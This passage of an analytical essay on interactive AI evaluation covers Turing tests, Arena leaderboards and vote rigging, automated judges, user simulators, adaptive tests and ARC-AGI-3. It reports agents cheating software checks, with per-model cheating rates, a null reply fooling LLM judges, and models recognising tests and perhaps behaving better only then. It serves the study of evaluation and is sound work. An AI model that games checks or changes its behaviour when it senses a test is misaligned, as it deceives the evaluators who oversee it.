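| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% |
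| Llama-3.1-405B with persona | 56% |
| Llama-3.1-405B without persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% |

The persona added nothing to GPT-4.5's knowledge of the world, so the 37-point difference came from how the model presented itself. Jones and Bergen chose the persona because it had worked best on earlier players, but they used new judges in the main study, so luck in that choice should not have inflated the 73%. The persona evidently suited habits that the new judges shared with the earlier players.

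Jones and Bergen don't think it matters whether the credit belongs to the model or to the people who wrote its prompt, since developers could train a model to behave the same way. They also argue that superficial tricks cannot fully explain the result, because the model had to seem more human than a real person. But the interrogators decided what seemed human, and few tested the abilities that Turing had in mind. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. GPT-4o did about as well as ELIZA, a far less capable system. Some interrogators chose ELIZA as the human because they thought an AI would not be so rude.

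A perfect imitator would win half its games, but GPT-4.5 with the persona won 73%. Interrogators who reversed all their verdicts would have been right 73% of the time, so the conversations contained clues to who was human, but people misread them. The result also depended on the interrogators. Llama with the persona won 65% of its games when the online workers judged and 45% when the students did, perhaps because the students found it easier to recognise a fellow student.

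Jones and Bergen treat a win rate above half as especially strong evidence of a pass, but Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, treat it as a sign that the test is flawed. They compared a simple test with a more demanding one, using the same very small model, Llama 3.2 1B. In the simple test, judges chatted with one partner for two minutes and then said whether it was human. In the demanding test, judges chatted with a person and the model side by side for five minutes, after passing a quiz on the instructions. The judge and the human partner both earned a bonus if the judge identified the model.

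Without a persona, 28 of 41 people recognised the model in the simple test, compared with 27 of 29 in the demanding one. With a persona, 18 of 41 recognised it in the simple test and 22 of 31 in the demanding one. These groups are small, but differences this large would seldom arise by chance.

The experiment changed the time, the format and the incentives together, so it cannot show which of them helped. The two accuracy rates also mean different things, because every partner in the simple test was an AI. Someone who always suspected a machine would have scored 100% in that test, while guessing in the demanding test gives 50%. Catching such a small model also doesn't show that the same test would catch GPT-4.5. Rahimov and colleagues cite a three-party test without a time limit in which interrogators recognised GPT-4 Turbo 97% of the time, but that model is older than GPT-4.5.

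Turing might not have accepted a pass that relied on a specially chosen persona. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) argues that he meant to exclude machines engineered specifically to pass. In a 1951 lecture, Turing said that arranging a machine's education to produce a result planned in advance would be "a gross form of cheating". He knew that people readily see intelligence in machines. Gonçalves argues that Turing still wanted ordinary people as judges, partly because experts who understand how a machine works tend to deny that it is intelligent.

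Whatever the test shows about intelligence, Jones and Bergen's result supports the narrower claim that, in 2025, a language model with a suitable persona could pass for a person in a short chat with an untrained stranger. This evidence is useful to anyone trying to prevent online fraud, and a multiple-choice test could not have provided it.

### Choosing the model that voters prefer

Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, is a website that ranks AI models by public vote. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how a visitor types a prompt and sees answers from two unnamed models. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting, and the site then reveals the models' names. The votes are converted statistically into ratings, and a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests. Visitors write their own prompts, which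 makes the questions hard to learn in advance.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies had tested many private versions of a model on the site and published only the best result. They counted 27 private versions that Meta tested in the months before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had models on the leaderboard.

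To see how much choosing the best score could raise a model's result, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. The paper also simulated testing more versions, but reports the result inconsistently. Its summary of findings gives a gain of about 100 points from ten versions, while the main text gives about 50 points from 20.

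Arena replied that the simulated gain depended on how much variation between versions the researchers had assumed. Its own estimate was a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and it expected even this to disappear as new votes came in. It added that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped.

A rough calculation supports Arena on how much luck can raise a score. If a model wins about half its contests, its rating has a standard error of about 6 points after 3,000 votes. The luckiest of 50 identical versions would then score about 14 points too high. A gain of 50 or 100 points would require real differences in how much voters like each version.

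But those differences are also a problem for anyone who reads the leaderboard as a ranking of general ability. New votes correct a lucky score, but they do not help if a developer has picked the version that best suits Arena's voters. LMArena has called it "a positive thing" when testing helps models optimise for people's preferences. That goal is reasonable for a pleasant chatbot, but a hospital or law firm may want something else.

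The version of Llama 4 that Meta entered on the LMArena leaderboard differed from the one it released publicly. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena then added the public version as a separate entry.

According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, in September 2025 it began marking a model's score as preliminary if the votes came from anonymous testing before release, until enough new votes arrive. Singh and colleagues had wanted Arena to publish every score and limit the number of versions, but under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, companies may still test several unreleased versions, see the results privately and withdraw a version during testing. The new rule addresses scores inflated by luck, but readers still cannot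 tell how many versions a company tried.

### Rigged votes and attractive formatting

People can also try to corrupt the votes. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, simulated attacks using about 1.7 million past votes to avoid interfering with the real leaderboard. They found that a few hundred dishonest votes could improve a model's rank, though simpler attacks needed more than 10,000 to gain one place.

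Huang and colleagues (2025) worked with the site's developers on defences such as logins and limits on how often someone can vote. They conclude in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* that these defences make an attack much more expensive. Arena also began removing votes from users with abnormal voting patterns in September 2025. The simulations show that the ranking was vulnerable but don't establish that anyone had successfully rigged it.

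Honest voters can be misled too, or at least influenced by things other than the content of an answer. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang estimated the effect of style by adding it to the statistical model behind the ratings:

P(A wins) = σ(*β*_A − *β*_B + *γ* · Δ)

Here *β* is a model's strength, Δ is the difference in style between the two answers, *γ* is the weight voters give to style, and σ converts the total into a probability. Each style feature has its own *γ* and Δ. Length had by far the largest effect. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models of 2024, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. The adjusted ranking has been Arena's default since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026). LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* reports that answers with a positive tone also won slightly more often.

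Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, studied 137,293 votes on a similar site run by the French government. They adjusted for formatting, length, vocabulary and sentence structure. Answers with one standard deviation more bold text had 11% higher odds of winning, which would raise an even chance to about 52.6%. This is a small effect on one vote, but models differ consistently in how they format answers. Adjusting for all the style features moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking. One of Mistral's models fell 33 places, and GPT-5.3 rose 43.

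Longer conversations may make voters less susceptible to formatting. The same difference in bold text was associated with 15.8% higher odds of winning when people voted after one exchange, but only 3.1% after several. Zilinskas and colleagues warn that this does not prove conversation changes how people judge, because users chose whether to continue. Those who continued may have had different needs or read more carefully from the start.

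It is also unclear whether the adjustment makes the ranking more accurate, because clear headings can be part of a good answer and a longer answer may be more complete. Across 38 models, the unadjusted French ranking correlated at 0.72 with an index of benchmark results from Epoch AI. The correlation was 0.70 after the researchers adjusted for formatting and 0.64 after the full adjustment. These differences are too uncertain to show which ranking is better, but they don't support the idea that removing the effect of style gives a better measure of ability. An experiment could test this idea by showing voters the same content in different formats.

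The conversation can also introduce bias. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into contests partway through. It found that voters favoured the answer on the left, and that a model had an advantage if its developer had also made the model used earlier in the chat. Arena now adjusts for both effects. Evaluators can correct such biases once they have measured them, but new ways of interacting may introduce others.

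### Automated judges

Human votes are slow and expensive, so many tests use a language model to grade answers. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) showed that a "null model", which gave the same irrelevant reply to every question, could fool early automated judges. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge compares each answer with another model's, the null model won 86.5% of the comparisons after an adjustment for length. It also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench.

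The null model could not read the questions, so its score did not reflect the ability the tests were meant to measure. It had not memorised any answers either. Replacing the tests' fixed prompts with new ones would not necessarily have helped, because the weakness was in the judge. An ordinary check on a judge, such as comparing its grades with people's on a sample of normal answers, could easily miss this problem, because the judge may grade normal answers well and still fail on a reply designed to exploit it.

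Developers now use automated judges to assess whole sessions with agents. In October 2026, Arena began using a language-model judge instead of simple rules to detect an agent's failed commands. The rules had counted some correct tests and empty searches as failures. The new judge takes into account what each command was for and why it failed.

Two weeks earlier, Arena had also changed its steerability score, which had measured only whether an agent fixed a mistake after a user's correction. An agent that made no mistakes got no credit, so a developer optimising for the score would have had no reason to prevent them. The new version also rewards getting things right the first time.

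A model judge can correct the errors of a crude rule, but it does not remove the incentive to get a high score from the judge, which led some of Rosu and Wang's auditors to manufacture alarming findings. Having people check a random sample of high scores would help catch this, especially if they look at what the agent did as well as the judge's explanation.

### Agents that cheat in software environments

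In a software environment, a program usually checks whether an agent has completed the task, and the agent may satisfy the check without doing the work. NIST calls this evaluation cheating when a model exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how evaluators implemented it, in a way that undermines the measurement. The definition does not require intent to deceive. An agent may simply have learned in training that passing the check brings a reward.

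Cheating can make a measurement almost meaningless. METR estimates an agent's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the agent has a 50% chance of completing. In 2026, its estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from about 11 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the model's cheating.

How to score cheating depends on the purpose of the evaluation. Counting it as success gives the model credit for long tasks it may be unable to do, while counting it as failure may deny the model credit for tasks it could have done honestly. A company that wants finished work has good reason to count cheating as failure. An evaluator trying to rule out a dangerous ability cannot safely do that, because a model that cheated may still have the ability. Such an evaluator would do better to fix the loophole and run the task again.

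Agents also differ greatly in how often they cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), from the security company Gray Swan, gives results for 25 scenarios.

| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Differences this large in how often agents cheat could, like uneven contamination, rank a weaker agent above a stronger one if the benchmark doesn't detect cheating. These rates are for Gray Swan's scenarios, and an agent may cheat more or less on other tasks.

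### What the evaluator gives away

The system, and often its developer, learns something about the examiner from every question. On Arena, companies that serve their own models receive the prompts visitors send to those models. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's prompts. When Cohere tested three versions of a model instead of one, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Private testing therefore lets a company choose among several scores and collect more data on what voters ask.

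That data can be valuable. Singh and colleagues trained a model on a mixture of examples and increased the share of Arena data from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of prompts taken from the site, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts with an automated judge, so the result does not show how much human votes would improve. Still, the result is evidence that prompts from an interactive evaluation can help a developer prepare for similar ones.

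A system can also notice that it is being tested. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models transcripts from tests and from real use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for the human comparison group. Both the models and the people recognised tests more easily when the transcripts showed agents at work than when they showed ordinary chats.

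These results suggest that agent tasks can be easier to recognise as tests than fixed questions are. One likely reason is that a longer interaction has more room for unrealistic details, such as a company with no old emails. But recognition often does less harm to a fixed test of knowledge. A model that recognises a mathematics exam could deliberately do badly, but it still has to solve the problems to do well. A model that recognises a test of whether it will steal data can behave well during the test, even if it would steal data elsewhere.

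Improvements in behaviour are hard to interpret when a model may recognise that it is being tested. When AISI replayed the Mythos 5 incident, newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested. They may have become safer, or they may have behaved better because they recognised the test. Believing that it is being tested can also make a model more dangerous, as Mythos 5 had often mistaken real targets for part of the test. Evaluators can look for both effects by varying how realistic a scenario seems, keeping the model's choice the same, and checking whether its behaviour changes.

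## Can an interactive evaluation be repeated, compared and checked by others?

Suppose an examiner interviews systems A and B and gives A 80% and B 70%. B got a question about dates wrong, so the examiner spent most of B's interview on dates, while A got a mixture of topics. The ten-point gap might come from the systems or from the questions. In the earlier arithmetic example, giving both systems the same 1,000 problems more than halved the margin of error on the difference between them. An examiner who asks follow-up questions loses that advantage because the two systems no longer get the same questions.

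Repeating the interview may not show whether the first result was right, because language models' answers vary from run to run. Each answer affects the next question, so a small early difference can lead to a very different test. Xuan and colleagues point out that slight changes in timing, the interface or a user's reply can have the same effect. They don't treat all this variation as noise, because systems in real use also meet changing conditions, but they want evaluators to work out which failures come from the system and which from the set-up.

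### The rehearsed demonstration

An interactive proof convinces only the person who ran it, and Shieber argues that the same is true of a Turing test. In his example, the "cooked demo", a presenter questions a program in front of an audience but keeps to a line of conversation she knows it can handle. The program's sensible replies impress the audience, although the presenter has learned nothing about how it would respond to other questions.

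An audience watching the conversation live can't tell whether it was rehearsed, because they don't know how the presenter chose her questions. A transcript also leaves out the questions she avoided, what she would have asked after a different answer, and what she told the developers beforehand. A spontaneous interview and a rehearsed one could therefore produce identical transcripts. According to Shieber, the only way to know that a demonstration isn't rigged is to ask the questions yourself.

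A reviewer of Shieber's paper objected that scientists can also publish false or rigged results, yet other people still learn from experiments they haven't run. Shieber agreed and replied that readers trust scientific publishing largely because incorrect results fail to replicate. An outsider can therefore rely on someone else's interview if other examiners can run similar ones and get similar results.

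An examiner can also reduce the need for trust by depositing her questions with a third party before the test. Outsiders can then check that she didn't change them afterwards, though the developer might still have seen them. It would be safer if the developer handed over a final version of the system before a public lottery picked the questions. But a lottery can't choose a good follow-up question, so an adaptive examiner needs some other rule that outsiders can check.

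### How closely do simulated users resemble real ones?

Many interactive tests use simulated users because they are cheap and always available. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun et al., 2026) tested how much simulated users change the results. The study used τ-bench, in which an agent handles requests from airline and retail customers. GPT-5.2 was the agent, and 451 people and 31 language models played the customers in the same 165 tasks.

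The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with one. Each simulator played every task three times, so picking the highest of 31 rates would add only about four points by luck. The simulators made the agent's job easier by being polite and giving more information at the start. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29% of people's.

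Four models specially trained to imitate people erred in the other direction, with success rates below 63.6%. The researchers attribute this to the models' trouble following complicated instructions, not to greater realism. When they told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually and show frustration, its overall similarity to people on 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

A simulated user can give a fairly accurate average success rate but large errors on particular groups of tasks. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 retail tasks by how often a GPT-4o agent had succeeded in five runs with a simulated user, taking three tasks at each level from zero successes to five. The average success rate with the simulated user was therefore 50% by design, and with people in the United States it was 45.2%. But the agent succeeded with people 30.8% of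 the time on the tasks where it had always failed with the simulated user, and only 39.0% of the time on those where its simulated rate was 60%. Luck may explain part of the gap on the hardest tasks, since an agent with a true success rate of 30% on a task would still fail five times in a row about 17% of the time.

The agent's score also depended on which model simulated the user. Across all 115 retail tasks, it scored 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. Simulated results differed from results with real users by an average of 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent also succeeded less often with the second group.

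Checks for user simulators can miss serious faults. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, planted ten kinds of fault in a simulator, such as approving broken work or pursuing the wrong goal. Of four existing sets of checks, two detected six of the faults, one detected five and one detected none. None detected the simulated user favouring a particular agent, even though this changed the agents' ranking. The researchers' own set of checks detected all ten faults, but it was designed in response to these gaps. It only narrowly detected the simulator that stopped too early, rating the normal one higher 56% of the time, where chance would be 50%.

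Simulators also need to do more than sound human. In a study for *SWE-Together* (2026), a coding benchmark, annotators who saw a real and a simulated user side by side picked the simulated one as real 46% of the time, close to chance. But Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, found that a simulator can do well on measures of human likeness without reproducing the success rates and kinds of failure that agents have with people. Complicated requests are especially hard to simulate. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026), when the simulated user had seven pieces of information to convey, GPT-5.6 Luna never produced a conversation that met all the criteria for coverage, naturalness, quality and ending properly. The best simulator, which had special training, did so 12.6% of the time.

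A comparison may be right even when the scores behind it are wrong. *HAS-Bench* (2026) reports that working with a simulated user improved a GPT-4.1 agent's results with each of four simulators, though by different amounts. But agreement between simulators is weaker evidence than agreement with people, because the simulators may all be too cooperative. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare agents on all the tasks, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check the ranking.

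### Adaptive tests with a fixed rule

Item response theory, mentioned earlier as the basis of many adaptive exams, makes the choice of questions mechanical. Its two-parameter model gives the chance that a system of ability *θ* answers a question correctly:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. Test makers estimate both from the answers of many earlier systems. An adaptive test then repeats four steps:

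1. Estimate the system's ability from its answers so far.
2. Calculate how informative each unused question would be at that ability.
3. Ask the most informative one.
4. Update the estimate, and stop when it is precise enough or the budget runs out.

Fisher information, the usual measure of how informative a question is, equals *a*²P(1 − P) in this model. Suppose the current ability estimate is 0.5 and three questions remain.

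| Question | Discrimination *a* | Difficulty *b* | Chance of a right answer | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Q2 | 2 | 1 | 27% | 0.79 |
| Q3 | 2 | 3 | 0.7% | 0.03 |

The test selects Q2. Q1 matches the system's ability exactly but separates stronger systems from weaker ones less sharply. Q3 separates them as sharply as Q2 does, but it is so hard that this system will almost certainly fail it, so the answer would reveal little. The standard error of the estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information. Reducing it to 0.28 would take about 16 questions like Q2 or about 50 like Q1.

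*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) applies this rule to language models. On HellaSwag, the most informative questions for a weak model early in training differ greatly from those for a strong one, so no short fixed list suits both. On MMLU, the method used a fiftieth as many questions as ordinary sampling and gave less variable results. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies the same rule to safety benchmarks.

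Systems that answered different questions can still be compared, because the model puts their abilities on one scale. An outsider who has the questions, their parameters and the system's answers can also recalculate every choice, so a presenter can't steer the conversation. But the scale assumes that a question is equally difficult for all systems of the same ability. That assumption fails if one system has memorised the question, and each memorised answer affects the score more in a short test. The method makes a score more precise for a given amount of testing, but its questions come from a fixed pool, so it can't generate new ones or test an ability that the pool leaves out.

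### New tasks from a random seed

Merlin-Bench, from November 2026, generates a new problem for each test and uses a fixed program to check the answer. Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework*, built it with 100 test cases from 15 families of problem. Each test works as follows:

1. The evaluator draws a random seed, and a generator turns it into a problem, such as a pair of graphs to tell apart.
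2. The agent receives the problem, the rules and a connection to a verifier program.
3. The agent has 600 seconds to prove its claim to the verifier. It cannot start again after a rejection.
4. The verifier accepts or rejects the proof.
5. A separate audit checks the transcript and whether the agent kept to its limits on time and tools.

In 36 cases the agent sends one message, which the verifier checks directly. Another 40 take several rounds, and 24 use practical proof-checking tools such as Lean. In the cases with several rounds, the chance that the verifier accepts a false claim is below 2^−23, or about 1 in 8 million, whatever strategy the agent uses. For the graph problem, the verifier achieves this with 24 secret coin tosses. In five of the six families, the verifier cannot reject a correct proof by bad luck, and in the sixth the chance is below 1 in 10 billion.

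The bound of 2^−23 applies to the claim an agent is proving, such as that two graphs differ, not to the claim that one agent is better at proofs than another. That comparison depends on a sample of 100 cases, and scores vary from run to run. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 62 cases and Claude Opus 5 solved 59, but Sol's total had a standard deviation of 2.0 over three runs, so a difference of three is weak evidence that Sol is better. The harness, which is the software around the model, can also change the score. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 36 cases with one harness and 32 with another.

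Shu and colleagues have released their code and data, so an outsider can draw a new seed and act as the verifier, which Shieber thought was needed to rule out a rigged demo. Random seeds prevent developers from memorising answers, but not from practising on the same kinds of problem. In one experiment, GPT-5.6 Terra's success on 48 practical proof tasks rose from 36.1% to 51.4% when it read a study guide based on Sol's work on the other cases.

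The selection of cases may also have favoured Sol. The designers kept a case only if Sol could complete it in time when given the reference solution, which would exclude any case that another model could complete but Sol could not. The approach works only where a program can check the answer rigorously, so it can't assess legal advice or a conversation with a patient.

### A fixed budget and a hidden answer

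In the story puzzles described earlier, Yue and colleagues make comparisons fairer by giving every system the same stories, number of rounds and judge, so only the systems' questions differ. Each story has a written explanation, so an outsider can check the judge's replies against it. Gemini 3 Flash solved 14 puzzles, GPT-5-mini solved eight and Qwen3-Max solved two. Grok 4.1 Fast was both the judge and one of the six competitors, so it might have interpreted its own style of question more accurately than the others'.

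The same researchers adapted 52 difficult mathematics problems so that a system could either ask the judge whether an intermediate step was right or submit a final answer. For comparison, they let the system make several independent attempts (five for Gemini), using about the same total amount of text. Systems solved more problems with the judge, and Yue and colleagues conclude that repeated attempts underestimate ability.

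But the judge had the solution and answered each question about a step with one of four replies. Each reply can carry up to two bits of information, so 20 replies could give the system up to 40 bits of help. The higher score is good evidence that a system can use a reliable adviser, but not that it could solve those problems alone.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes the earlier versions, which had fixed puzzles, as tests of "passive fluid intelligence". In the new games, an agent sees a grid of coloured cells and a list of allowed moves, and must work out the rules and the goal by playing. The games are interactive but have no active evaluator, so every system can play the same ones.

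*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) measures how many actions a system needs in a game it has never seen. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) explains that the score for each level compares that number with a human baseline, the upper median of the number of actions people needed. The penalty for extra actions is quadratic, so if the baseline is 40 actions, an agent that takes 80 gets (40/80)², or 25%, and one that takes 120 gets 11%. This discourages trying every possible move, but an overall score of 25% could come from solving every level slowly or from solving a quarter of them efficiently.

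Scores rose quickly during 2026, and they depended heavily on the harness.

| Date | System and set-up | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | Semi-private | 0.51% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol, official harness | Semi-private | 7.78% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol, official harness | Public | 13.33% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol, Schema harness | Public | 95.35% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | Semi-private | 62.7% |

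The first four results appear in Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, and the last in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Schema harness has a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens and use it to plan. It left the model's weights unchanged but allowed a second try at games that scored below 80 and kept the better result. The games were also public, so designers could study them while building a harness. Even so, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes a large improvement to a smaller change, which let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its earlier reasoning and condense a long history.

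*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in results released on 4 December, but only with a special set-up called a provider adapter. Tufa Labs won the associated competition with 72.56%. Competitors had to run their systems offline on limited hardware, which makes their results easier to compare. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard in nine hours on a single graphics processor. The system kept files of confirmed rules and rejected ideas as it played.

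### What an outsider needs to know

Xuan and colleagues compare documenting an interactive test's protocol to documenting a dataset, because both describe what the system was tested on. The table lists what a report must include before an outsider can rely on it, and how much of this a fixed dataset provides without extra work.

| What to report | Why it matters | Does a fixed dataset supply it? |
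|---|---|---|
| The protocol, fixed in advance, including starting conditions and when to stop | An examiner could otherwise stop at a flattering moment | Yes, if the scoring rule comes with the questions |
| The examiner, simulator and judge, with their versions and instructions | A different examiner gives a different test | It needs no examiner or simulator, but it may need a judge |
| The system, including its harness and tools | The same model can score 13% or 95% | No |
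| The budget of rounds, time and computing power | More chances usually raise the score | Only the number of questions |
| All trajectories, including failures | A few good conversations may be unrepresentative | The questions, but not the system's answers |
| The number of attempts and versions tested | The best of many results is partly luck | No |

With a fixed dataset, outsiders don't have to trust the examiner's choices, but they still have to trust the developer, who could report just the best of many scores.

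Even a complete report may not make a test repeatable. Seshadri and colleagues considered using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models in the original τ-bench paper, but its developer had already retired it. Anyone repeating a test with a retired examiner has to substitute another one, while a dataset from the same year still has the same questions. An open-weight examiner avoids this problem because anyone can keep a copy. Repeating a test can also be too expensive. ARC Prize reports that testing GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 cost $26,000, which few independent researchers could afford to spend on checking one result.

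Publishing every trajectory also reveals the tasks, so future systems may train on them. Evaluators who generate tasks from random seeds can publish the old tasks and generate new ones. Those with a limited supply of secret tasks could let an independent auditor read the trajectories in private and publish them after retiring the tasks, though the public would have to trust the auditor until then.
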